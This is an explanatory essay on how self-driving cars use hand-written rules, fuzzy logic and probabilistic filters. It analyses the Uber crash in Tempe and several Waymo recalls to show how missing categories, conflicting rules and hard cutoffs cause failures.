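Only people who can see the rules get these advantages. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria its cars or remote assistants use when deciding to proceed despite a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). NHTSA would not have needed to ask if Waymo had published those criteria. It also asked whether Waymo believed its approach complied with each applicable traffic law, and why. For each incident, NHTSA requested a brief explanation of any decision that led to a possible violation, and video alongside renderings of the car's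 planned paths and its predictions for other road users.

Robotaxis combine rules with learned components, so the crashes and recalls below are not evidence about rules alone. In several of them, a learned component probably supplied the condition that triggered a rule. They also show how systems failed when situations that developers had handled separately occurred together.

### A person the categories left out

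The woman in Tempe did not fit any of Uber's categories well, and each time the software changed her label, it erased the record of her movement. The software could predict that someone would jaywalk if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label. Smart Cities Dive's report that Uber had not programmed the car to react to jaywalkers is therefore slightly too strong.

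People on foot were not especially rare on that road. At the NTSB's request, the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day along about 500 feet of it. An event nearby probably inflated the count, and not all of those people crossed. But brick paths on the central reservation looked like a walkway to the road, and the city had put up signs telling people not to cross there. People often ignore such signs, so the case was foreseeable. The category was missing because of how the designers had chosen the system's categories, and a more typical pedestrian at the same spot would have had a better chance.

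Other hand-written rules then made the outcome worse. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a stationary object and planned to steer right around her. At 1.2 seconds, it reclassified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, and the plan no longer worked. The emergency rule then delayed braking for one second. After that, another rule applied. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

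Uber had designed these rules on the assumption that a human operator would take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The software did not alert her when it began delaying braking, only 0.2 seconds before the crash. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking did not intervene either, because it was designed to switch off during Uber's tests. The car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph.

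A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency rules worsened the crash. At 1.2 seconds before the collision, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Tempe police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to take hold, the car would still have hit her, but at around 15 mph. So even a crude rule, such as braking fully for anything about to be in front of the car, could have greatly reduced the force of the crash, however the software classified her.

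Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as permitted even when it could not avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because Uber had already studied this crash in detail, the claim is good evidence that it had fixed this flaw but weak evidence about flaws nobody had found.

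### Two sound rules that collide

The school-bus example above closely follows a real defect. Waymo's cars were supposed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles and to stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing. Waymo told NHTSA in its December 2025 recall filing that a car yielding to a school bus could determine that it might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

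Both rules are sensible, and both had been in place for some time without causing this behaviour. It began with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the release, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in a bus's way when it had not done so before. The conflict between the rules was therefore probably older than the release, but it had done no harm because the conditions for both rules seldom held at the same time. The engineers' change to the prediction software made those conditions coincide more often.

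NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes one such encounter in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm.

Waymo's engineers found the conflict in October while investigating an increase in such events. They finished fixing all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event Waymo attributes to the defect. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The fix, as Waymo describes it, resembles a rule change, in that the software no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying put for a school bus. Engineers could find the fault, state it in a sentence and correct it, as defenders of rules promise.

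The violations continued, however. By late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 cases, including some after the recall (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody recording and reporting the violation.

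The new ranking may not have covered every version of the conflict, or the cars may have had several reasons for passing buses, of which Waymo had removed only one. There is some evidence for the second explanation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes at least one Austin case after the fix in which the car drove on because a remote assistant had wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. Atlanta's schools also counted nine violations from May 2025 onward, a period that starts three months before the release that Waymo blamed. If any of the nine happened before August, the changed predictions cannot have caused those.

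Waymo's priorities have conflicted in freeway construction zones as well as around school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the company's earlier recall over construction zones partly to cars "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards.

### An officer hidden by traffic

Ranking the rules does not help when the higher rule no longer seems to apply. On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, probably the one in Austin where a Waymo had a low-speed collision that month. The Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

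Most of these details come from the car-news site AutoSpies, whose article *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the filing for recall 26E087. AutoSpies is not a strong source, but a shorter report in The Straits Times agrees on the main point, that the car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes to be the whole driverless fleet. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November.

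AutoSpies concludes that the car apparently did not retain the officer's instruction. The car may instead have retained it but treated it as expired once nobody was visibly giving it, which would look the same to a bystander.

A state machine makes the design problem easier to see. Suppose the car enters a state called "held by officer" when it detects the signal to stop. The engineers must decide what lets it leave:

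- If it may leave when it no longer detects a stop signal, a lorry that hides the officer for three seconds releases the car.
- If it may leave only when an officer waves it on, it obeys through the gap. But if the officer gets into a patrol car and drives away without waving, it waits indefinitely.
- If it may leave after losing sight of the officer for 20 seconds, it handles the passing lorry, but a bus that stops in front of the officer for 30 seconds defeats it.

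Human drivers handle these cases easily because they know why the officer is there. They expect an officer hidden by a lorry to reappear behind it, and they notice when the patrol car leaves and other drivers start obeying the lights again. Engineers can add a rule for each of these clues, but each new rule needs its own exit condition, which may also be hidden from view.

Losing sight of an officer behind traffic is similar to losing the woman's movement history in Tempe. In both cases, the car had useful information but acted without it after its sensor readings changed. The Tempe failure was simple to fix, because an object's past movement remains true whatever its label. The officer's case is harder because an instruction expires, and it is difficult to tell when.

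### A truck that did not go where it pointed

A car can also recognise an object, track it and apply the right rule, and still go wrong because it predicts that the object will behave like others of its kind. In Phoenix in 2023, two Waymo cars hit a pickup that a tow truck was dragging backwards. They had detected the pickup but predicted its movement wrongly.

If the software predicted that the pickup would go where it pointed, the error could have been several metres. Most vehicles travel roughly in the direction they point because their wheels roll forwards and backwards, not sideways. Suppose a tow truck is pulling a pickup straight down the road at 10 metres per second (22 mph), with the pickup's body at an angle of 20 degrees to the lane. A forecast based on the direction of the body will have the pickup moving 20 × sin 20°, or nearly 7 metres, to one side in two seconds. A lane is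 about 3.5 metres wide, so the forecast puts the pickup well clear of the lane when it is still half in it.

The assumption is correct for almost every vehicle on almost every day, so it is useful and ordinary testing would not expose it. It may have been learned rather than written as a rule. A network trained on millions of normally moving vehicles could easily acquire the same assumption, and no single line of code would contain it.

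RSS might have coped better here, because its following rule uses the pickup's current position rather than a prediction of where it will go. Suppose the Waymo was travelling at 15 metres per second behind a pickup travelling at 10. With the values used earlier, the minimum distance is about 34 metres. The Waymo would have had to brake once it came closer than that, as long as the pickup was partly in its lane. This is a good reason to keep a simple rule as a check on a more sophisticated forecast.

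The second car repeated the first one's mistake. Every car in a fleet that runs the same software will make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas one human driver's misjudgment of an odd load tells us little about how the next driver will react. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 after these two minor collisions, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. The shared software also made the problem easier to fix, since a single update corrected all of them.

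### Counting the combinations

Rules interact, so engineers who add a condition have to consider it alongside all the others. Suppose a car's rules depend on 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the light is red, an officer is present, a bus is loading or the lane is closed. Each condition doubles the number of possible situations, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. At one minute each, an engineer would need nearly nine working years to consider them all. Ten more conditions would bring the total to more than a billion.

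Defenders of rules reply, with good reason, that most of these situations do not need separate thought. A car should brake for a child in front of it whether or not the road is wet, a bus is loading or the light is green. Suppose engineers rank 20 rules, one for each condition, and the highest-ranked rule whose condition holds determines what the car does. The top rule alone covers half of the combinations, and the top five cover 97%. Engineers can then check each pair of rules for conflicts, and there are only 190 pairs. The school-bus conflict was between two rules, so a careful review might have caught it before any car drove past a bus.

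Engineers sometimes have to consider more than two conditions together. A red light outranks the aim of keeping traffic moving, for example, but an officer waving the car through reverses that order. There are 1,140 groups of three conditions and 4,845 groups of four. A computer can go through all million combinations in seconds, but it can only check them against requirements that somebody has written. It will flag a case where the car passes a loading bus only if the engineers have specified that the car must never do so.

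A default action covers situations in which no rule applies, and a good one can make a missing category harmless. A car that slows for any unknown object that might enter its path doesn't need a category for people pushing bicycles. Uber's car instead treated unknown objects as stationary by default. Changing that default would probably have protected more people than adding a new label. But it would also have made the car brake unnecessarily more often, and Uber had added its one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. A default can also be too mild for the hazard. Waymo's cars slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not always stop, which is the defect described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

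Priorities and defaults therefore answer much of the objection that there are too many combinations, but they help less with conditions that nobody included. "The towed vehicle's wheels are turned" would not have been among the 20 conditions, so an engineer could have reviewed all million combinations without coming across the case of the Phoenix pickup.

The count also depends on each condition being plainly true or false, but a car's sensors produce distances, speeds and degrees of confidence, so engineers have to set cutoffs. A car programmed to slow for anyone within 10 metres of its path will slow for a person 9.9 metres away but not for one 10.1 metres away.

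## Fuzzy logic in robot control

*Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) offered an alternative to hard cutoffs like the one at 10 metres. An object belongs to a fuzzy set to some degree between 0 (not at all) and 1 (fully), whereas an ordinary set either includes it or doesn't. A curve called the membership function gives the degree for each measured value. For example, a person could be "near" to degree 1 at 5 metres, 0.5 at 10 metres and 0 at 15 metres.

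Fuzzy logic lets engineers write rules in everyday words, such as "if the obstacle is near and the car is closing fast, brake hard", and several rules can partly apply at once.

### A braking controller, step by step

Suppose a car brakes according to two measurements, the distance to the object ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing. The engineers set "near" to 1, or fully true, up to 10 metres, falling linearly to 0 at 30 metres. They set "fast" to 0 up to 2 metres per second, rising linearly to 1 at 10 metres per second. "Far" is one minus "near", and "slow" is one minus "fast".

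An object is now 18 metres ahead, and the gap is closing at 4 metres per second. The controller works out the braking in four steps:

1. It converts the measurements into degrees, which engineers call fuzzifying. The distance is near to degree 0.6 and far to degree 0.4. The closing speed is fast to degree 0.25 and slow to degree 0.75.
2. It combines the two conditions in each rule by taking the smaller degree. "Near and fast" therefore holds to degree 0.25.
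3. It applies every rule, using that degree as the rule's weight.
4. It turns the weighted recommendations into one command, which engineers call defuzzifying. Here it takes a weighted average.

| Rule | Weight | Braking (m/s²) | Weight × braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and fast | 0.25 | 8 | 2.00 |
| Near and slow | 0.60 | 3 | 1.80 |
| Far and fast | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Far and slow | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
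| Total | 1.50 | | 4.55 |

The car brakes at 4.55/1.5, or about 3.0 metres per second squared.

If the four rules used hard cutoffs halfway along each slope, at 20 metres and 6 metres per second, the controller would brake at 3 when the object is 19.9 metres away and not at all at 20.1 metres. The fuzzy version brakes at 2.84 and 2.82 at those distances, so a sensor error of 20 centimetres makes almost no difference. In *The uses of fuzzy logic in autonomous robot navigation*, Saffiotti (1997) attributes the robustness of fuzzy controllers to this interpolation, because similar inputs produce similar actions.

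The example is a simple Takagi-Sugeno controller, in which each rule outputs a number. A rule can also output a formula, such as braking that increases with closing speed. In a Mamdani controller, each rule outputs a fuzzy set. "Brake gently" might be a triangular curve that peaks at 3 metres per second squared. The controller cuts off the top of each rule's curve at the rule's weight, merges the remaining shapes into one, and uses the braking value at the merged shape's centre of gravity. Mamdani rules are closer to how a driver would describe the task, while Takagi-Sugeno rules need less computation and are easier to analyse mathematically.

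### A plastic bag and a rock

The controller brakes at 3.0 whether the object 18 metres ahead is a plastic bag or a rock, because its only inputs are distance and closing speed, which are the same in both cases. Adjusting the curves for "near" and "fast" cannot make it distinguish between the two objects.

Engineers could add an input for how solid the object is and write rules for it. A car can measure distance directly with a laser pulse, but it has no comparable sensor for solidity, so that value would have to come from other software, most likely a neural network that recognises objects in camera images. This hybrid could handle ordinary bags and rocks well. But if the network gave a strange pale rock a solidity of 0.1, the fuzzy rules would use that wrong value and the car would brake only weakly.

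Blending two categories removes the jump between them, but it does not help if both lead to the wrong forecast. The Uber crash in Tempe illustrates this. Software that classified the woman as half "vehicle" and half "bicycle" would not have needed to switch labels, so it could have kept the record of her movement. But the two forecasts were that she would stand still or that she would move along the next lane. Their weighted average would have been that she would move slowly along that lane, so there would still have been no reason to brake.

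### Fuzzy rules on real robots

Researchers began using fuzzy control in mobile robots in the 1980s. According to Saffiotti's survey, Sugeno and Nishida built a model car in 1985 that drove between two walls using a single rotating sonar. They based its rules on observations of a human driver. The car moved at 1.7 centimetres per second and coped badly with sensor errors. Many later controllers followed walls or painted lines, tracked planned paths, or avoided obstacles. Several ran only in simulation.

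Flakey, built at the research institute SRI, was one of the more capable real robots controlled by fuzzy logic. *A Fuzzy Controller For Flakey, An Autonomous Mobile Robot* (Saffiotti, Ruspini and Konolige, 1993) describes how its controller blended heading for a goal with avoiding previously unknown obstacles. One rule activated obstacle avoidance to the degree that an obstacle was close, and another activated goal-seeking to the degree that none was. At intermediate distances, Flakey went round an obstacle while still tending towards its goal. It came second in a 1992 robot competition, where a judge called it the "only robot I felt I could sit or lie down in front of" and then did so.

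The unknown obstacles were missing from Flakey's map, but its sensors supplied the positions its rules needed. A slow robot in an office should nearly always go around anything solid, so Flakey had little need to classify objects and could have avoided a type its designers had never considered. This is an advantage of simple avoidance rules, whether or not they use fuzzy logic. A car at 45 mph cannot rely on such rules as much, because swerving or braking hard for every object is dangerous.

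Fuzzy rules also let a robot navigate in real time without expensive sensors or a detailed model of its surroundings, according to *Introduction to fuzzy logic control with application to mobile robotics* by Tunstel, Lippincott and Jamshidi.

But averaging can fail when rules conflict. If an obstacle is directly ahead and the rules recommend turning 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right with equal weight, the average is zero and the robot drives straight into the obstacle. Saffiotti describes several remedies. Some designers changed the defuzzifying step to pick one of the two peaks. Others required the rule writer to avoid such ties or rank the behaviours that could conflict. One team passed the tie to a higher-level planner.

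None of these remedies gives a general way to tell when the controller should average two recommendations and when it should choose one. Suppose a car is stopped behind a loading school bus, and the controller gives "stay" a weight of 0.7 and "clear the way at 5 metres per second" a weight of 0.3. The weighted average is 1.5 metres per second, so the car creeps past the children. A rulebook with a strict ranking handles this case much better.

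Saffiotti also acknowledges that designers who write a controller without a mathematical model can check it only by testing. The braking controller above has a fault that testing would reveal. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second when it detects a stationary object 40 metres ahead. Steady braking at 5 metres per second squared would stop it just in time. But the controller treats the object as fully "far" and brakes at 3 metres per second squared for the first 10 metres. It then brakes harder, but eases off as the closing speed drops, and the car hits the object at about 1.4 metres per second, or 3 mph.

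Each of the four rules looks sensible, and the problem isn't apparent from their wording. Engineers could easily fix it by extending "near" or by braking harder for "far and fast", but they would have to find it first. The RSS formula for safe distance does not have this weakness, because it is derived from the laws of motion. Mathematicians can also prove some properties of fuzzy controllers if they have a model of the vehicle, but fuzzy control appealed to engineers in large part because they didn't have to build one.

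### A parking controller meets a longer vehicle

A fuzzy controller can fail when conditions change after engineers have tuned its rules. In *Fuzzy Logic based Autonomous Parking Systems*, Wang and Zhu (2019) started with a controller that had parked a one-fourteenth-scale model car in tests where the car's size, the parking spaces and the floor stayed the same. They then simulated the controller with a bus-sized vehicle at the same scale. The vehicle turned too widely and hit the one in the next space.

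The solution was a second set of fuzzy rules that supervises the first. It estimates the turning radius by dividing the vehicle's speed by its rate of turn, and slightly corrects the steering if the radius is wrong. A similar supervisor adjusts the motor power when the ground is rougher or smoother than usual. In simulation, the long vehicle now parked without a collision.

The printed rule tables contain 76 rules for the original controller and 85 for the supervisors, so preparing for two kinds of change more than doubled the number of rules. The engineers also had to anticipate both changes. The steering correction responds to the turning radius rather than to length itself, so it might also help with a soft tyre, which Wang and Zhu never considered, but it would not help with a shopping trolley rolling behind the car.

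Engineers can also set the membership functions from data instead of by hand. In a companion paper, Wang and Zhu replaced the separate supervisors with a decision tree with six outcomes, one for each combination of three ground conditions and two vehicle lengths. In their training procedure, different vehicles drive over different surfaces, and the recorded deviations from the ideal speed and turning radius determine where "coarse" ends and "fair" begins. They tested the result in simulation on the same two kinds of disturbance.

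Neuro-fuzzy controllers arrange the fuzzy rules as a neural network. Training shifts the curves in many small steps to match recorded examples. If human drivers typically brake harder than 3.0 when they are 18 metres from an object and closing at 4 metres per second, training might move the edge of "near" outwards. The trained controller is easier to interpret than an ordinary neural network, but it depends just as much on recordings, so it has as much difficulty learning from rare events.

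Type-2 fuzzy logic allows for uncertainty about the curves. Engineers might say that 18 metres is "near" to a degree between 0.5 and 0.7, rather than exactly 0.6. If "far" is still one minus "near", the four braking rules then give a range from 2.8 to 3.2, and the controller might use the middle. Hani Hagras reported in 2004 that type-2 controllers outperformed ordinary fuzzy ones on real robots, indoors and outdoors, and needed fewer rules. This is useful evidence that they cope with changing ground and noisy sensors. But the range does not reflect uncertainty about what the object is, so it would be the same for a bag and a rock.

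### Thousands of rules, and ways to avoid them

A fuzzy controller can need very many rules. If it has five inputs and describes each with five terms, such as "very near", "near", "medium", "far" and "very far", a complete rule table has 5⁵, or 3,125, rules. A sixth input brings the total to 15,625. Saffiotti gives the general formula as Kⁿ, for K terms and n inputs. One robot in his survey, MARGE, had 16 sonars. Even with two terms for each sonar, a complete table would have 65,536 rules, not counting any inputs from its two cameras.

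Designers have several ways to reduce the number:

- They can merge inputs. One team in Saffiotti's survey combined 24 sonar readings into three values, for left, centre and right. With five terms each, those need only 125 rules, but the robot loses the detail within each group.
- They can split the task into separate behaviours, each with a few inputs. Kaminka (1997), in *Real-World Robot Navigation Using Fuzzy Reaction and Deliberation*, controlled an office robot with 28 variables using fewer than 100 rules. A complete table with just two terms per variable would have had 268 million. The behaviours' outputs then have to be combined, which brings back the problem of averaging left and right.
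- They can arrange the rules in layers, so that the results of one group become the inputs of the next.
- They can start with a larger set and let a computer remove rules that seem to contribute little.

*Enhanced Emotion Enabled Cognitive Agent Based Rear End Collision Avoidance Controller* (Riaz and Niazi, 2017) criticises earlier fuzzy controllers for having too many rules, which can slow down their decisions. Its car calculates a level of "fear" and has three driving rules. The car may accelerate freely at low fear, is more cautious at medium fear, and brakes at high fear. Calculating the fear requires three further tables of 25 rules each. The design shows the benefit of layering, since a single table with the same six inputs and five terms per input would need 15,625 rules instead of 75. A comparison with other controllers should still count these 75 rules as well as the three driving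 rules.

Even small tables are hard to keep free of errors. In a table of 25 rules that rate how undesirable a collision is, one rule covers the case where the car has fully achieved a highly important goal. The printed rule rates the undesirability "very high", but the paper's own test of that case gives 0.085, which counts as "very low". This may only be a misprint, but somebody would have to check a table of 3,125 rules for similar errors.

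Riaz and Niazi also describe how another team reduced 39 collision-avoidance rules to five with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves candidate solutions by repeatedly selecting and varying them. They object that the program stopped after a fixed 30 rounds, whether or not it had found the best set of rules. If the program scores each set on typical driving, it will also tend to remove rules for rare events that do not come up in the tests.

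Unlike most of the car controllers described here, the fear-based one was tried in a real vehicle. Riaz and Niazi installed it in a prototype and, by their account, tested it on a public road. The car followed a human driver at 1 to 3 metres per second (2 to 7 mph) and braked when the driver did. In ten further trials, a pedestrian suddenly appeared in front of the car, and it braked successfully each time.

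Ten successes in ten trials are encouraging but statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The test also provides little evidence about how the car handles unfamiliar objects, because its sonars supplied only a distance. A cardboard box in the same place would probably have produced much the same response. Although the obstacle appeared suddenly, the rules already covered short distances.

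### The claim that fuzzy logic avoids a rule for every situation

In *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over control*, Narayanan (2019) claims that fuzzy logic ensures "no over-reliance on programming rules for every particular situation". His system assesses whether a car should take over from its human driver. Three sensors provide scores for distance to the vehicle ahead, position in the lane and speed, and the system converts each score into degrees of low and high risk. It then separately assesses whether taking control is right and whether it is good, and combines the two assessments into a number from 1 to 10.

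The part that judges right and wrong has two rules. If all three risks are low, taking control is wrong, and if all three are high, taking control is right. For speed, the degree of low risk falls from 1 at 40 mph to 0 at 80 mph, while the degree of high risk rises from 0 to 1. At 60 mph, with the other two risks fully high, the second rule applies to degree 0.5. The claim is correct to this extent, since no speed needs its own rule.

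But three inputs that can each be low or high have eight combinations, and the two rules cover only two of them. Suppose the car is travelling at 90 mph, perfectly centred in its lane but so close to the vehicle ahead that it may crash within seconds. Neither rule applies. The first has a weight of zero because speed and distance are not low-risk at all. The second has a weight of zero because lane position is not high-risk at all, and the controller uses the smallest degree as the rule's weight.

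When no rule applies, the MATLAB software that Narayanan used returns the midpoint of the output scale, 5.5, by default. In his results, 20 of the 308 simulated moments have exactly 5.5 for both right and good. He calls this a "grey state" and says there appear to be mitigating circumstances, such as a low risk in one of the three measurements. A simpler explanation is that no rule applied. The number looks like a moderate judgement, but it would be the same whatever the danger. This is arguably worse than an error message, because a later stage of the software cannot distinguish it from a real result.

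Narayanan then trained a rule-learning program on the 308 simulated moments, and it sorted all of them correctly into the fuzzy system's three classes. It did equally well when he held back a tenth of the data at a time for testing. But the fuzzy system had assigned the classes that counted as correct, so the program had only learned to reproduce that system's classifications. The test included no new kinds of situations and no real driving.

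Narayanan built another controller for a different problem, whether to swerve when someone is certain to be hurt. It had new rules and three new inputs: the risk of death from going straight on, the risk of death from swerving, and the age of the pedestrian ahead. A new kind of situation still required new inputs and rules. He described the parameters as a demonstration and left the choice of variables and rules to future designers. They could fill in the missing combinations, but they would then be writing rules for particular situations.

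A weighted average also cannot fall outside the range of the values being averaged. In the braking example, the result always lies between 0 and 8 metres per second squared, the lowest and highest values that any rule recommends. The controller cannot steer, reverse or wait for a police officer to wave the car on unless someone has written a rule for it. Fuzzy logic can therefore handle an unforeseen distance or speed that lies between foreseen ones, but it cannot interpolate to an officer at a red light or a pickup towed backwards, because neither lies between any two cases in its rules.

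### Are degrees of truth a kind of probability?

An object that is "near to degree 0.6" partly fits the description "near", which is different from having a 60% chance of being near. The car has measured its distance as 18 metres, and a more accurate measurement would not settle whether 18 metres counts as near. By contrast, an object with a 60% chance of being a rock either is one or isn't, and a closer look would show which. Zadeh's *Theory of Fuzzy Sets* describes fuzziness as imprecision that arises when a class has no sharp boundaries.

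The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman argued in the 1980s that probability could handle this kind of imprecision as well, so a separate theory was unnecessary. On his view, we can be uncertain about how people use words, so "near to degree 0.6" becomes a 60% chance that a person would call 18 metres "near". Researchers could check that number by asking people.

It also casts doubt on the rule of taking the minimum. If "near" has a probability of 0.6 and "fast" a probability of 0.25, the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 0.25, depending on how the two are related. If they are independent, it is 0.15. The minimum rule always gives 0.25, the highest possible value. A defender of fuzzy control can reply that the braking controller does not need probabilities. Its weights are a convenient way to draw a smooth curve from measurements to braking, which engineers can judge by how well the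 car brakes.

In 1993, the computer scientist Charles Elkan raised a logical objection in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*. The braking example can illustrate it. In ordinary logic, "the object is not both fast and not near" means the same as "the object is near, or it is neither fast nor near". Fuzzy logic uses the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and one minus the degree for "not". With "near" at 0.6 and "fast" at 0.25, the first statement is true to degree 0.75 and the second to degree 0.6. Elkan proved that if fuzzy logic had to give all such equivalent statements equal degrees, it could have at most two different degrees of truth, which would defeat its purpose.

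Supporters answered that fuzzy logic does not accept all the equivalences of ordinary logic. "Near or not near" is only 0.6 true of the object at 18 metres, which they consider reasonable for a borderline case. This seems an adequate defence of the mathematics, but an engineer who rewords a rule in a seemingly harmless way may still change how the car behaves.

Elkan's explanation for the practical success of fuzzy controllers is more relevant to rare events. He noted that they typically had few rules, went from input to output in one short step, and were tuned until they worked, so errors had little chance to build up. This suggests that their good record on small, well-defined tasks may not carry over to large ones. Saffiotti thought layered controllers answered this concern about size, and Kaminka's office robot supports him, but neither example comes close to the variety of a city street.

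Zadeh replied to the critics in 1995 that probability and fuzzy logic complement each other rather than compete. A sentence such as "there is a 70% chance that a pedestrian is near the kerb" seems to need probability for the 70% and a fuzzy set for "near". Saffiotti similarly recommends probability when the doubt comes from a random process and good estimates are available, and considers fuzzy methods useful when good estimates are lacking.

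Saffiotti also mentions that a fuzzy map can distinguish between conflicting evidence about whether a patch of floor is occupied and no evidence at all. A single probability of 50% could represent either. A fuzzy map can give both "occupied" and "free" a degree of 0.5 when the evidence conflicts, and 1, meaning "entirely possible", when the robot has never looked. The robot can then go and explore the unseen patch. A map that uses probabilities can make the same distinction if it also records how much evidence lies behind each number.

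Saffiotti concedes, however, that a membership degree has a less well-defined practical meaning than a probability. Engineers can check whether probabilities are well calibrated, but they have no comparable test of whether 18 metres is "near" to degree 0.6. Probability is also the more natural choice for the bag and the rock, because the car needs an estimate of how likely the object is to be a rock. A membership degree of 0.5 for "rock" would instead describe an object halfway between a bag and a rock.

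## Probabilistic tracking and planning

If an object ahead could be a bag or a rock, software that uses probabilities can assign one to each possibility and update them with each new measurement. Engineers call the set of probabilities a belief. A belief can cover what an object is, where it is, how it is moving, and whether anything is there.

### Predicting and updating

A Bayes filter revises a belief in a loop. It predicts how the situation has changed since the last measurement, then updates that prediction with the new one. Suppose software is tracking a person who has a 90% chance of being at the kerb and a 10% chance of being in the road:

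1. Predict. The motion model gives a person at the kerb a 10% chance of stepping out in the next half-second. The chance that the person is in the road rises from 10% to 19%.
2. Update. The camera software reports "in the road". It gives that report 80% of the time when a person is in the road, and 5% of the time when they are at the kerb. The two possibilities get weights of 0.19 × 0.8 = 0.152 and 0.81 × 0.05 = 0.0405.
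3. Normalise. The software divides both weights by their total so that they add up to one. The chance that the person is in the road is now 79%.

The next loop starts from 79%. The filter stores no earlier measurements because it assumes the belief already contains everything useful in them. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded this information from earlier measurements each time it relabelled the woman.

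Positions and speeds can take infinitely many values, so a practical filter can't store a probability for each one. A Kalman filter assumes that motion follows linear equations and that errors follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), so it only needs to store an average and a spread. Suppose it predicts that a car is 28 metres ahead, give or take 2 metres, and the radar measures 30 metres, give or take 1. The filter weights each value by its precision and estimates 29.6 metres, give or take 0.9.

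That final spread does not depend on the reading. If the radar had measured 60 metres, the estimate would have jumped to 53.6 metres, still give or take 0.9, even though such a large mismatch suggests that something is wrong. Engineers often make the filter discard readings far from its prediction, which removes glitches but can also remove the first sign of a real, unusual event.

A particle filter represents the belief as hundreds or thousands of guesses, called particles, instead of a bell curve. Each particle is a complete description, such as "at the kerb and about to step out". The software moves every particle forward in time, weights it by how well it fits the next measurement, and copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights. Suppose half the particles have the person stepping out, and the next measurement is four times as likely if the person is stepping out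 than if not. That half then has 80% of the weight.

A particle filter can represent two separate possibilities that a single bell curve would average. But if every particle in the Tempe case had represented the woman as standing still or moving along the lane, reweighting them could not have produced one in which she walked across it.

### Registering an object without naming it

An occupancy grid divides the ground into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. *Combined Registration and Fusion of Evidential Occupancy Grid Maps* (2023) explains that such a grid "does not rely on an object model", so a laser return from a cell counts as evidence that the cell is occupied, whether it came from a bicycle, a sofa or something the designers never thought of.

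*Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (Berlenko and Krinkin, 2026) describes the usual way to update a cell. The software stores L = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the cell is full, and adds a fixed amount for each reading. A cell starts at p = 0.5, so L is zero. If one laser return raises p to 0.7, it adds 0.85 to L. Three such returns bring L to 2.54 and p to 0.93.

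In Tempe, a grid would have kept marking the cells around the woman as full no matter how often the software changed her label. But it would not have forecast where she was going unless the software also estimated how the filled cells were moving. *Predicting Future Spatiotemporal Occupancy Grids with Semantics for Autonomous Driving* (2023) is part of a body of research on forecasting the grid itself.

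A basic occupancy grid assumes that nothing moves. Software commonly keeps L, the log-odds that a cell is occupied, between −10 and 10. Once an empty cell has reached −10, it takes 12 laser returns to bring it back above 50%. At ten scans a second, that is 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 24 metres. Engineers can set a tighter limit or let old evidence fade, but then a few stray readings can make an empty cell look occupied.

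A bag and a rock can both fill a cell, so the grid does not show which of them the car can safely drive over. *Fusion of neural networks, for LIDAR-based evidential road mapping* (2021) points out that an empty cell is not necessarily drivable either, so the car needs separate software to find the road.

### The truth has to be on the list

When a Bayes filter normalises, it divides all the probability among the possibilities on its list. If the list contains only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and a self-driving car meets an object that is none of these, the filter still divides all the probability among those three classes. Each class's share is proportional to its prior (how common the class is) multiplied by its likelihood (the chance of getting these measurements from an object of that class).

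| Class | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 86% |
| Cyclist | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 12% |
| Pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 1% |

The software assigns an 86% probability to the object being a car, even though a car would produce these measurements only one time in a thousand. Normalising removes the information that every class fits badly, because it keeps only how the classes compare with each other.

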